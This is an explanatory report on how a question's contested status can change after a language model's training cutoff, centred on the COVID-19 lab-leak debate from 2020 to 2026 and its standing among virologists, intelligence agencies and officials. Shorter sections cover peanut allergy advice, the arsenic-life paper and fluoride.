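# Questions whose contested status changes after a language model's training cutoff

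## What is a question's contested status, and how can a model get it wrong?

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. From that text it learns answers to questions, and also which questions people consider settled and which they still argue about. Its information about what is settled can go out of date even when its answers do not. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in 2026 whether the virus that causes COVID-19 could have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the chatbot replies, "That is a debunked conspiracy theory." Many scientists would have said much the same in mid-2020. But a year later, in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021) described a laboratory escape as a "mainstream concern", although they still thought a direct animal source more likely.

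The invented reply combines two claims. The first is that the virus did not come from a laboratory, which may well be right. The second is that those who looked into the matter have agreed on this and dismissed the alternative, which is wrong in 2026. A better reply could keep the same best guess about the virus but drop the word "debunked". The second claim is about the question's contested status, meaning whether a named group, at a given date, treats the question as settled, disputed (rival camps defend different answers), open (few people claim to have the answer) or fringe (hardly anyone in the group takes the claim seriously).

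Researchers can measure a question's contested status without deciding which answer is true. For *DELPHI*, Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023) asked human annotators, five per question, to rate 29,201 Quora questions on how likely each was to stir strong emotion and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions on it. "Does God exist?" is high on both, "Is the Earth flat?" is low on both, and a question about the most cheerful breed of dog divides people without upsetting them. Only 2,281 questions averaged 4.0 or more on both ratings. Agreement among the annotators was fairly low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a question's status is itself somewhat uncertain.

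### How a model comes by a verdict

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text throughout its training collection. It has no list of settled questions, so it picks up verdicts from the way people write. This works fairly well on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates the internet, as Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. But the text reflects what was mainstream when it was written. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, a paper from early in the pandemic, lists an accidental or deliberate leak from a research laboratory among the conspiracy theories circulating at the time, and sentences like that one stay on the web after scientists have changed their minds. A stale consensus is a verdict that prevailed in the training text but no longer prevails.

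Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, ratings or written principles. This shapes whether it answers a question flatly, hedges (qualifies its claim or states it with less confidence), or describes the different positions.

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Its knowledge of a given subject may be current only up to an earlier date, called the effective cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the date at which the quality of their answers dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021.

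The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for instance by web search, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights alone. Chatbots with a search tool do not use it on every query. An automated routing system decides when to search, and companies do not disclose how it works, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

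A model may therefore give an outdated answer, without warning, to a question that does not look time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older and less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt. An EU rule had set the limit at 15 in February 2024, some months after the model's likely cutoff.

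### Whose verdict, and on what date

A question's status is always its status within a particular group, and groups can differ widely at the same time, as they do on the origin of COVID-19. In July 2026, NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported on virologists who speak of "overwhelming evidence" for an animal origin and on some US intelligence agencies that have low to moderate confidence in an accidental leak. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents the leak as the virus's true origin. The World Health Organization's advisory group rates spillover from animals as the best-supported hypothesis but calls the matter inconclusive until more data arrive. A model asked for the question's status therefore has no single correct answer to give and has to name the group whose view it is reporting.

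Even within one group, a question can be more or less settled. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts about the origin of COVID-19 in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The average probability respondents gave to a natural origin was 77%, and the median was 90%. A forum discussion, *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak*, quotes these figures alongside complaints that the survey used personalised invitations and included few biosafety specialists. If the sample is trustworthy, at least half of the experts were close to sure of a natural origin, while a minority doubted it enough to pull the average 13 points below the median.

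Groups also change their views at different times, sometimes in opposite directions. Peer-reviewed papers in 2022 and 2024 strengthened the case among virologists for the Wuhan market as the origin of COVID-19, while in 2025 the White House favored the laboratory hypothesis. A question's status can also change within a few months. *The new normal*, a survey of attitudes to pandemic restrictions, scored "COVID-19 virus is made in a lab" as a conspiracy belief in April 2021, alongside the belief that 5G networks cause the disease. The laboratory hypothesis gained so much attention while the manuscript was under review that the published version includes a warning to treat the measure with caution.

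The group whose views determine whether a question is contested can be chosen without the choice being stated. Sun and colleagues did state theirs, telling their annotators to judge the perceptions of the general public in the "Western world". A model trained on those labels would learn what that public considered controversial as of about 2023, and a question that specialists settled long ago could still score as highly controversial.

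### Four kinds of change

A claim can rise from fringe to disputed, as the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory did in 2021. Casadevall and colleagues trace this partly to a change in what the claim meant. In 2020 people mostly took it to mean that the virus was deliberately engineered. In 2021 the concern shifted to a lapse in biosafety, and scientists grew more willing to consider an escape once it was separated from the idea of engineering. The evidence was still largely circumstantial, and the engineered-virus claim did not gain the same standing.

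Contested status belongs to an exact claim, so a model that treats neighbouring claims as one will get at least one of them wrong. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of YouTube search results, checked its findings under alternative treatments of lab-leak videos but still counted the bioweapon story as misinformation. ChatGPT made a similar distinction in January 2023, when Sallam, Salim and colleagues asked it each of their questions twice on one day for *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy* (2023). On the virus's origin, it used the phrase "conspiracy theory" only for the idea that someone made the virus to force people to get vaccinated. When asked whether the virus was man-made, it gave the same best guess both times but described the disagreement differently. One reply cited the scientific consensus and left out the possibility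 of an accident, while the other added that some scientists had suggested a laboratory origin, without strong evidence.

When a disputed question becomes settled, the change is less newsworthy and probably easier to miss. Casadevall and colleagues give the example of HIV. Researchers used archived clinical specimens to date the virus's entry into human populations, which refuted theories blaming vaccination campaigns in Africa or deliberate human design. A model trained mostly on text from before the refutation would still present those theories as open possibilities.

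Settled verdicts can also be overturned, and the best counts come from medicine. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) assembled 512 medical questions on which the verdict of systematic reviews had changed, then scored eight models against both the outdated and the latest verdicts. The models scored higher against the outdated ones. This suggests that they rely on outdated knowledge, though any single answer could match the old verdict because of a reasoning mistake. Not every change is a reversal. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines and needed twelve categories to describe them. In physics, a dominant view has lost its position without a single view replacing it. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used a language model to score opinions in the literature on high-temperature superconductors,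 and found that an early favourite explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, gave way to many competing hypotheses.

The remaining kind of question stays settled among specialists, or on the documentary record, while politicians and commentators begin to dispute it. Barack Obama's place of birth is a clear example. When asked about such a dispute, a model has to report that it exists, but must not let the dispute change its answer to the factual question.

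### Two errors, and why curing one feeds the other

If we ignore differences between groups, we can compare a question's status in the training text with its status today. We count a fringe claim as settled here because the group had agreed that it was false.

| | Settled today | Disputed today |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in the training text | A firm answer fits, unless the verdict has flipped | Stale confidence: a firm answer to a live question |
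| Disputed in the training text | False balance: an even-handed answer to a closed question | An even-handed answer fits |

A model in the top-left cell can still be wrong. If the verdict was overturned after the training cutoff and the question has since settled the other way, the model is right to treat the question as settled but gives the old answer.

False balance is the older of the two ideas. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus on one side, and says it arises when journalists apply a well-meant principle, letting audiences decide, to facts that can be checked. A model can produce false balance without being out of date. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the chatbot Grok called climate change a serious threat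 but added that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe", and on another attempt criticized extreme rhetoric on both sides. Rival chatbots answered differently, though they presumably learned from much the same web text, so the more likely cause is something Grok's developer did after pretraining.

A developer might try to remove stale confidence by training the model to soften its firm verdicts, but the model cannot tell from its training text alone which verdicts have since changed. If 20 of 1,000 firm verdicts have come into dispute (these numbers are invented), softening all 1,000 improves 20 answers and makes 980 worse. A more selective rule, which catches four-fifths of the changed verdicts and wrongly flags a tenth of the others, improves 16 and makes 98 worse. A mild hedge on a settled question seems to do less harm than calling a live hypothesis debunked,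 but this is much less plausible for a both-sides answer about whether vaccines work.

People make this overcorrection too. After news in early 2023 that the US Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin, Fortune (2023) reported a tweet that had been read nearly 300,000 times. It listed a laboratory origin alongside the claims that school closures had failed and that masks are ineffective, and concluded, "Everything we skeptics said was true." A subtler version appears in research. *Not cool, calm or collected* (2023) rightly warned that a dataset of COVID-19 tweets might carry obsolete labels, since it marked support for the lab-leak theory as misinformation. But the paper justified the warning by saying that several US agencies had "concluded" that the virus most likely leaked, which is much firmer than the low-to-moderate confidence that NPR describes.

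Training a model to stand by the consensus when users push back helps it avoid false balance, but also makes it more likely to defend outdated verdicts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from scientific consensus when a user expresses doubt. The models did not adopt false balance, but some held firm only by accident, and their firmness did not carry over to other subjects or to later turns of a conversation. Holding firm is a mistake when the consensus has changed since training, because the doubting user may have newer information.

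### A changed status is not just a new fact

Models also miss plain events, but this differs from missing a change in a question's contested status. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." CJR recounts that two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. A new fact of this sort has a date and replaces one answer with another, and one reliable news story is enough to fix the error.

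A question's contested status can change while the best answer stays the same. "Probably from an animal" was a defensible best guess about the origin of COVID-19 in 2020 and still is in 2026, but how firmly to say it, which alternatives to mention and whether to call someone who raises them a conspiracy theorist have changed. Such a change usually has no specific date, and a single retrieved page may give only one group's verdict.

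Existing categories of facts do not quite capture a change in contested status. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes static facts from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which change with the viewpoint. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) uses the identity of the US president as an example of a temporal fact, and the ethnic group that lactose intolerance most commonly affects as an example of a disputable one. A change in contested status combines the two, because the spread of viewpoints changes over time. *DYNAMICQA* estimates disputability by counting how often Wikipedia editors reverse one another's wording, but a running total of reversals does not show whether a dispute started last month or ended years ago.

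The two failures can occur in one reply. When asked about Maduro, the search engine Perplexity wrote that he remained president "as of late 2025", which was accurate. It then added that sensational claims to the contrary "likely originate from misinformation", treating its own lack of information as evidence against the people reporting the news.

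## How did the status of the COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis change between 2020 and 2026?

People use "lab leak" for at least three claims. One is that researchers altered a coronavirus and it escaped. Another is that an unaltered virus infected someone during research, in the laboratory or on a trip to collect samples from bats. The third is that someone released a virus on purpose. The main alternative is zoonotic spillover, in which a virus passes from an animal to a person outside of research.

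These claims have never had the same status. Scientists and US intelligence agencies have treated deliberate release as a fringe idea from the start, and the agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. The escape of an unaltered virus went from being called a "conspiracy theory" to being considered a real possibility in the spring of 2021. The status of the engineering claim is harder to define, because most virologists still reject it while some American politicians now assert it. Official judgements often don't distinguish between the accidental release of an engineered virus and that of an unaltered one. In January 2025, for example, the CIA favoured a "research-related" origin, which could mean either an engineered virus or a badly handled bat sample.

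### The dismissal of 2020

Officials were already worried about misinformation before they had much evidence. On 3 February 2020, about a month after the first reports from Wuhan, the US National Academies held a one-hour expert call. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, declassified the agenda six years later (ODNI, 2026). The aim was to identify the data needed to understand the virus's evolutionary origins, and to respond better to the outbreak and the "resulting misinformation". Anthony Fauci, then head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had ten minutes on the agenda.

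Two publications then established the public view. On 19 February, 27 scientists published the first, a letter in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They did not distinguish between an engineered virus and one that had escaped from a laboratory. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had passed US grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal did not publish a fuller statement of his interests until June 2021.

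On 17 March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in Nature Medicine. They mostly argued that the virus had not been engineered. The part of it that binds to human cells works well, but not in the way computer models would have predicted, and the genome showed no sign of a known laboratory template. They argued more briefly against the virus having adapted in cell culture. They concluded that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible, although their arguments bear little on whether a researcher caught an unaltered bat virus.

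Some government analysts were less sure in private. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, an article from U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom that has sued for many of these records, describes an analyst's email from March 2020. The analyst wanted "a very high threshold" for concluding that scientists had manipulated the virus and favoured natural explanations as simpler, but also wanted a rigorous look at the Wuhan laboratory. In May 2020, analysts at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: an accidental leak of a modified virus, an accidental leak of an unmodified virus, and natural emergence.

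The Livermore analysts listed four conditions for a leak of a modified virus: the Wuhan institute would have needed a close relative of the pandemic virus, a genetic system for altering coronaviruses, experiments with the human receptor that the virus binds to, and a lapse in biosafety. They judged that all the necessary conditions were present in mid-to-late 2019, but did not conclude that a leak had happened. Still, a national laboratory was giving two-thirds of its weight to some kind of accident while the public literature described the idea as a conspiracy theory. The report stayed classified until 2026, so a model trained on public text from 2020 would have learned a firmer verdict than some government specialists held.

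Fact-checkers and platforms relied on the public verdict. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the virologist Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made. Intelligence officials were emailing one another about Yan's report that same week, judging by the subject lines in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026). In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made to the list of falsehoods it would remove.

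### The reversal of May 2021

In March 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", though the WHO's director-general said the team's conclusions were not definitive. Eighteen scientists then wrote in Science on 14 May that accidental release and zoonotic spillover "both remain viable". This gave politicians a respectable source to cite. For example, a letter in the records that ODNI (2024) released quotes that line and urges the US president to consider all credible theories.

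On 26 May 2021, President Biden announced that he had given the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. That same day, Facebook stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made. PolitiFact had withdrawn its ruling on that claim earlier in the month. Justin Hart, who writes the partisan newsletter Rational Ground, says that for two years people were labelled or banned for suggesting a leak. The formal dismissals were shorter. Facebook reversed its policy about fifteen months after the Lancet letter, and its removal rule had lasted less than four months, although fact-check labels were older.

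The change in May 2021 was mostly in what scientists, journalists and officials were willing to treat as a fair question. No new finding about the virus itself explains the timing. The most recent news was a Wall Street Journal report on 23 May that three researchers at the Wuhan institute had fallen ill in November 2019. Two years later, US intelligence agencies decided that the illnesses supported neither hypothesis, partly because allergies or colds could have caused the symptoms, according to Live Science's *Declassified US intelligence report finds no evidence of coronavirus 'lab leak'*.

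### Virologists and Washington move apart

After 2021, much of the published virology increasingly supported the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan as the origin of the pandemic. Two papers in Science in July 2022 mapped the earliest known cases, which clustered around the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on them, told NPR that he estimated the chance of such a pattern being a coincidence at 1 in 10,000. In September 2024, he and others reported in Cell that genetic traces of the virus and of wild animals susceptible to it were found together in one part of the market.

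US intelligence agencies moved the other way, but less than one would think from the headlines. They were divided when their 90-day review ended in August 2021, and the balance of their positions has changed twice since.

| | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory or research origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI (moderate confidence) | Three agencies |
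| June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low), CIA (low) | One agency, by subtraction |

As Hart observes, every agency that has publicly changed its position has moved towards the lab-leak hypothesis. But the Energy Department and the CIA were both previously undecided, and the number of agencies favouring a natural origin has not changed. Analysts use "low confidence" as a technical term for when their information is too scant, fragmentary or doubtful to defend a firm conclusion.

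ODNI's June 2023 report attributed the split among the agencies largely to differences in how they weighed intelligence reporting against scientific publications and how they treated the gaps in both. All of the agencies still considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible. These differences partly explain why the views of virologists and intelligence analysts diverged. A virologist gives a paper in Cell more weight than an analyst does, because the analyst's job is to ask what the Chinese government withheld before the paper was written.

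People most often cite the CIA's change of position. *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the change was not based on new intelligence, and that the Biden administration and its CIA director, William Burns, had requested the review. John Ratcliffe, President Trump's CIA director, ordered the assessment's release two days after he was sworn in. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *CIA admits COVID-19 most likely originated from Chinese lab leak* (2025) omitted the confidence level, which the article quoted. In training data that includes both the headline and the article, the firmer claim appears in the more prominent place.

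James Erdman, a CIA officer who had reviewed the origins files for the Director of National Intelligence, later testified to a Senate committee. Republican senators Paul and Johnson (2026) forwarded his written testimony to Ratcliffe in May 2026. According to Erdman, eight of the ten people on a CIA review team favoured the lab-leak hypothesis in late 2022, nearly all with low confidence. He said managers then replaced that finding with a statement that the agency might never "precisely" know the origin. He also testified that senior leaders told the analysts to choose a side in November 2024, again without significant new information.

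These are one witness's allegations, and a CIA spokesperson dismissed them as "dishonest political theater". Erdman's written statement also credits doctors with "curing COVID-19" using cheap drugs, which is a reason to be cautious about his scientific judgement. But if he is right about the sequence, the agency's official position changed about two years after its analysts' opinion did, so the date of the announcement is a poor guide to when anyone's evidence changed. Erdman also could find no documentation for the National Intelligence Council's position beyond a vote in which five of six officers chose a natural origin.

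Two official statements in 2025 disagreed about the virus's origin. In April, the White House replaced some government COVID-19 websites with its "Lab Leak" page. In June, the WHO's advisory group of 27 scientists reported, after three years of work, that the available evidence favoured spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It added that it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak, and the WHO's director-general kept "all hypotheses" open. German newspapers had reported in March that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately favoured a laboratory origin since 2020.

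### What 2026 added

The memo behind the CIA's shift toward a lab origin became public in June 2026. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes it as a 14-page National Intelligence Council paper dated 17 January 2025, which the group obtained through a lawsuit. In it, the CIA joins the FBI and the Energy Department in favoring a lab origin, four agencies and the Council still favor a natural origin, and both hypotheses remain plausible. Two agencies had changed their confidence levels "because of new reporting", but the released text conceals their names and what the reporting contained. The agencies also planned an independent study by a panel of outside experts, but the memo does not show whether the panel was ever convened.

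The same week, on 18 June, the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released 67 documents totalling nearly 400 pages. In a statement titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, her office (ODNI) treated the leak as established and accused Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. In *Press Releases 2026* (2026), ODNI described the Wuhan research as "now widely viewed" as the source of an unintentional leak. This description is odd because the office's own Council still leaned towards a natural origin in its latest known memo.

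The documents support less than the statement claims. The first is the Livermore report, and many of the others are email chains, press items and published papers, including "Proximal Origin" and a blog post by the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) arguing for a natural origin. U.S. Right to Know, which is no defender of Fauci, found that the release went further than the records appear to support. The emails show him briefing analysts and taking part in their discussions. They also show that in July 2021 officials considered asking him to review the origins assessment but decided against it because he would seem to have a conflict of interest. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, noted that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

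In late July the chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, Rand Paul, published what he said were more than 1,100 pages of Fauci's diaries. Paul argued that Fauci's private writing contradicted what he had told the country. CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that some entries, including those on Fauci's early uncertainty, matched what he had already said in interviews and in his 2024 memoir. KIOS's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026) quotes the letter in which Fauci's lawyers accused Paul of fixating on "imaginary crimes".

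At the hearing on 29 July, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination and declined to answer more than 100 questions, including what day it was, according to Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026). Paul said the committee would vote the following week on holding him in contempt. Democrats on the committee called the hearing a partisan exercise with "predetermined conclusions". More than 150 scientists signed a public letter defending Fauci against the charges, but the letter is only indirect evidence of their views on the virus's origin.

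In November, ODNI re-released the January 2025 memo with fewer redactions. According to Hart, one restored sentence gives the CIA's confidence in its judgement as low. An agency spokesman had told reporters this in January 2025, so the redacted information was already public, but from June to November readers of the memo saw the CIA's conclusion without that qualification. On 23 November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer claims intelligence reports on the origin remain readable after redaction, which undercuts ODNI's position that it cannot release more.

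Much of what was written that year therefore linked COVID-19 with a laboratory, though very little new evidence emerged about where the virus came from. The Associated Press reported on the day of the hearing that no new scientific information supported a leak.

### The best evidence on each side

The argument for a market origin starts with geography. The early cases in the 2022 papers were centered on the market, including cases in people with no known connection to it. Swabs from the area where traders had kept live animals tested positive for the virus most often. Early patients carried two slightly different lineages of the virus, which the researchers interpreted as two separate jumps from animals to people. The 2024 paper located susceptible wildlife in the same part of the market as the virus.

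Supporters of the lab-leak hypothesis reply that Chinese doctors at first looked for patients with a link to the market, so the map may partly show where they looked. A crowded market could also have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere, and nobody has found an infected animal there. Supporters of a market origin answer that a search based on market links should not find patients who lived nearby but had no link to the market, though a search centred on nearby hospitals might.

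This dispute about the case map can greatly change the estimated probability of a leak, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking a leak and a spillover equally likely, and accepts that a leak would produce such a map only once in 10,000 times, while a spillover at the market would almost surely produce it. The probability of a leak then drops to about 0.01%. Now suppose the same person sees a 10% chance that the map only reflects where doctors looked, in which case it would look the same whatever the origin. The chance of seeing the map after a leak is now 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, and the probability of a leak is about 9%. A modest doubt about the data thus turns near-certainty of a spillover into a strong preference for that explanation.

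The argument for a laboratory origin also starts from geography. The virus's closest known relatives come from bats in Yunnan province and Laos, more than a thousand kilometres from Wuhan, while the Wuhan institute had studied SARS-like bat coronaviruses since 2005. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* gives three reasons that persuaded the analysts who favoured this origin. The first known clusters occurred only in Wuhan, the institute's staff collected samples around China and could have carried a virus back, and their papers described coronavirus work under biosafety conditions that the analysts thought inadequate.

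Virologists reply that most large Chinese cities have laboratories that study coronaviruses, that doctors first notice many outbreaks in city hospitals, and that the wildlife trade also moves viruses over long distances. The SARS virus of 2002 reached people in Guangdong, although its relatives also live in bats elsewhere. The Wuhan institute did have the sequence of a related virus, RaTG13, whose genome is 96% identical to that of SARS-CoV-2. The remaining 4% amounts to about 1,200 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters, and scientists do not regard RaTG13 as the direct ancestor.

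The main evidence offered for the engineered version of the hypothesis is a 2018 research proposal. EcoHealth Alliance and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, asked a Pentagon research agency to fund work that included inserting furin cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. A human enzyme cuts the virus's spike protein at this site, which helps the virus enter cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, but its closest known relatives do not. Paul called the match between the proposal and the virus a "smoking gun" at the July hearing (Gungor, 2026, *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing*).

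The match is suggestive, but the agency turned the proposal down, and no public record shows that anyone did the work. More distantly related coronaviruses have acquired such sites naturally. The agencies reported in 2023 that they had no information tying the institute's genetic engineering to SARS-CoV-2 or to any virus close enough to have been its source. Fauci has argued that the bat viruses in the NIH-funded experiments were too different to have become the pandemic virus. That argument covers only the experiments his agency funded, not other work the institute may have done.

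The most helpful evidence for either explanation is still missing. No infected animal, or sample from one, has been found to support the market explanation, and no record has surfaced that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. In an October 2023 memo quoted by Hart, the National Intelligence Council said such a record would be a "significant factor" if it surfaced. Chinese authorities control access to most of the sources that could provide either kind of evidence. On the public evidence, the market explanation is stronger because positive findings support it, while the laboratory explanation rests mainly on opportunity. The missing records are still a good reason not to call the matter closed.

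### Where each group stands at the end of 2026

Virologists who study the question lean heavily towards an animal origin, and many are nearly certain of it. A minority consider it unresolved. Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary virologist, told NPR that researchers should keep investigating "with an open mind" while reducing the risks of both natural and lab-related outbreaks. Respondents to the 2024 expert survey gave a research accident an average probability of 21%, which makes it a minority view but not a fringe one. The WHO has not changed its position since June 2025.

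The US intelligence agencies are divided as the January 2025 memo describes, and no later assessment has replaced it. Within the administration, the White House and Gabbard's office have both presented a leak as fact. According to NPR's summary, the administration also leaves open the possibility that the leak was intentional, although the agencies ruled out in 2021 that the virus was a weapon. Members of Congress are divided largely by party.

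The American public reached a conclusion before the government did. Polls in early 2023 found that roughly two-thirds of Americans thought a laboratory was the more likely source of the virus.

### The dates set against training cutoffs

The table below pairs these events with the cutoffs that developers published for seven models. The last column is an inference from the dates and describes the text available to each model, not the model's answers. Developers sometimes add newer material in fine-tuning. Meta's documentation for Llama 2, for example, lists a pretraining cutoff of September 2022 but tuning data from as late as July 2023. The dismissals of 2020 also remain in all text collections made later. The last few months before a cutoff are likely to be thinly covered, which matters for the Cell paper, for example, because it was published less than two weeks before GPT-5's cutoff.

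| Model | Published cutoff | Latest major events before the cutoff | Status the text would have carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 | None; the cutoff precedes the first known cases | None |
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | Science letter, Facebook's reversal, 90-day review | Newly disputed, with about fifteen months of dismissals against four months of reconsideration |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | Science papers on the market | Disputed in public, with virologists moving towards the market |
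| GPT-4o | October 2023 | Energy Department and FBI judgements, ODNI report | Disputed, with agencies split and most virologists favouring an animal origin |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Cell paper, days before the cutoff | Much the same, with a stronger scientific case for the market if the paper registered at all |
| Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | CIA judgement, German press reports | Disputed, with three US agencies now on the laboratory side, two of them at low confidence |
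| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | White House page, WHO advisory group's report | Asserted as a fact by the US administration, judged less likely by most virologists, inconclusive for the WHO |

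## Which other claims have changed status, and what counts as a change?

Other claims have changed status for clearer reasons than the lab-leak hypothesis did. Since 2015, a clinical trial, a journal's retraction, a lawsuit and a cabinet secretary's order have each changed an official position on a scientific question. Specialists had made up their minds thirteen years before the retraction, and they had not changed their views when the secretary issued the order.

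### Peanuts: a trial reverses the advice

In 1998 a British government committee advised families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts away from children until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000. It was plausible that avoiding peanut protein early in life would make a child less likely to become allergic to it, but nobody had tested this in a trial.

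In 2008 George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. Peanut allergy was about ten times as common in the British children (1.85% against 0.17%), although Israeli babies ate far more peanut. The two groups could have differed in other ways, so the comparison only gave reason for doubt. The American academy dropped its advice the same year without recommending the opposite, which left the question open for about seven years.

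The same researchers settled the question in February 2015 with a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy). They enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. Among infants whose skin test showed no sensitivity at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters were allergic to peanut at five. Among those with mild sensitivity, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The old advice, which was meant to prevent allergies, had probably caused some of them.

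American guidelines adopted early introduction in 2017. A later British trial in the general population found no statistically significant effect in its main analysis, so the evidence for the new advice is strongest for high-risk infants. An out-of-date model could repeat the advice of 2000 or report the uncertainty of 2008 to 2015 as if it were current.

### Arsenic life: a journal retracts what specialists had already rejected

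In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in Science that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow on arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs, and could build arsenic into its DNA. NASA promoted the finding at a press conference. Other microbiologists soon objected that the growth medium contained enough stray phosphate to keep the cells alive, and that the team had not purified the DNA well enough. Science printed eight critiques in 2011. In July 2012, two other groups reported in the same journal that the bacterium tolerates a great deal of arsenic but still needs phosphate.

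Science did not retract the paper until July 2025. Its editors did not allege fraud. They had come to think that a journal should also retract a paper when its experiments do not support its main conclusion. The authors objected and stood by their data.

The retraction date marks an editorial decision about an old paper, made thirteen years after the claim's status changed. This is a practical problem for people who test language models, because a list of retractions is a tempting source of questions when every entry has a date.

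### Fluoride and children's IQ: regulators and courts reopen a question

American utilities that add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows up to 4. It chose that limit in the 1980s to prevent crippling skeletal fluorosis, a severe bone disease. Erzen's *‘As Long as You’re Not Crippled, You’re Fine’* recounts this from an interview with a lawyer who sued the agency. For decades, health agencies treated most other objections to fluoridation as fringe.

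Campaign groups petitioned the EPA in 2016 to regulate fluoridation as a risk to the developing brain, and sued when it refused. Broze recounts the case from the standpoint of an opponent of fluoridation in *Federal Court Overturns Historic Fluoride Ruling*. Judge Edward Chen heard two weeks of testimony in June 2020, then suspended the case and waited almost four years for a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body.

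In August 2024, the reviewers reported with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. They found too little data to judge 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level American utilities aim for. A month later, Judge Chen ruled that fluoridation at that level poses an "unreasonable risk" of reduced IQ.

The two conclusions fit together because the law the groups sued under does not require proof of harm at the actual dose. Chen started from a level at which he accepted that harm occurs. Even if that level is as high as 4 milligrams per litre, the EPA's customary tenfold safety margin lowers the acceptable exposure to 0.4, which is less than 0.7. He wrote that he was not finding that fluoridated water certainly injures health. A headline reading "judge finds that fluoride lowers IQ" would have obscured that distinction.

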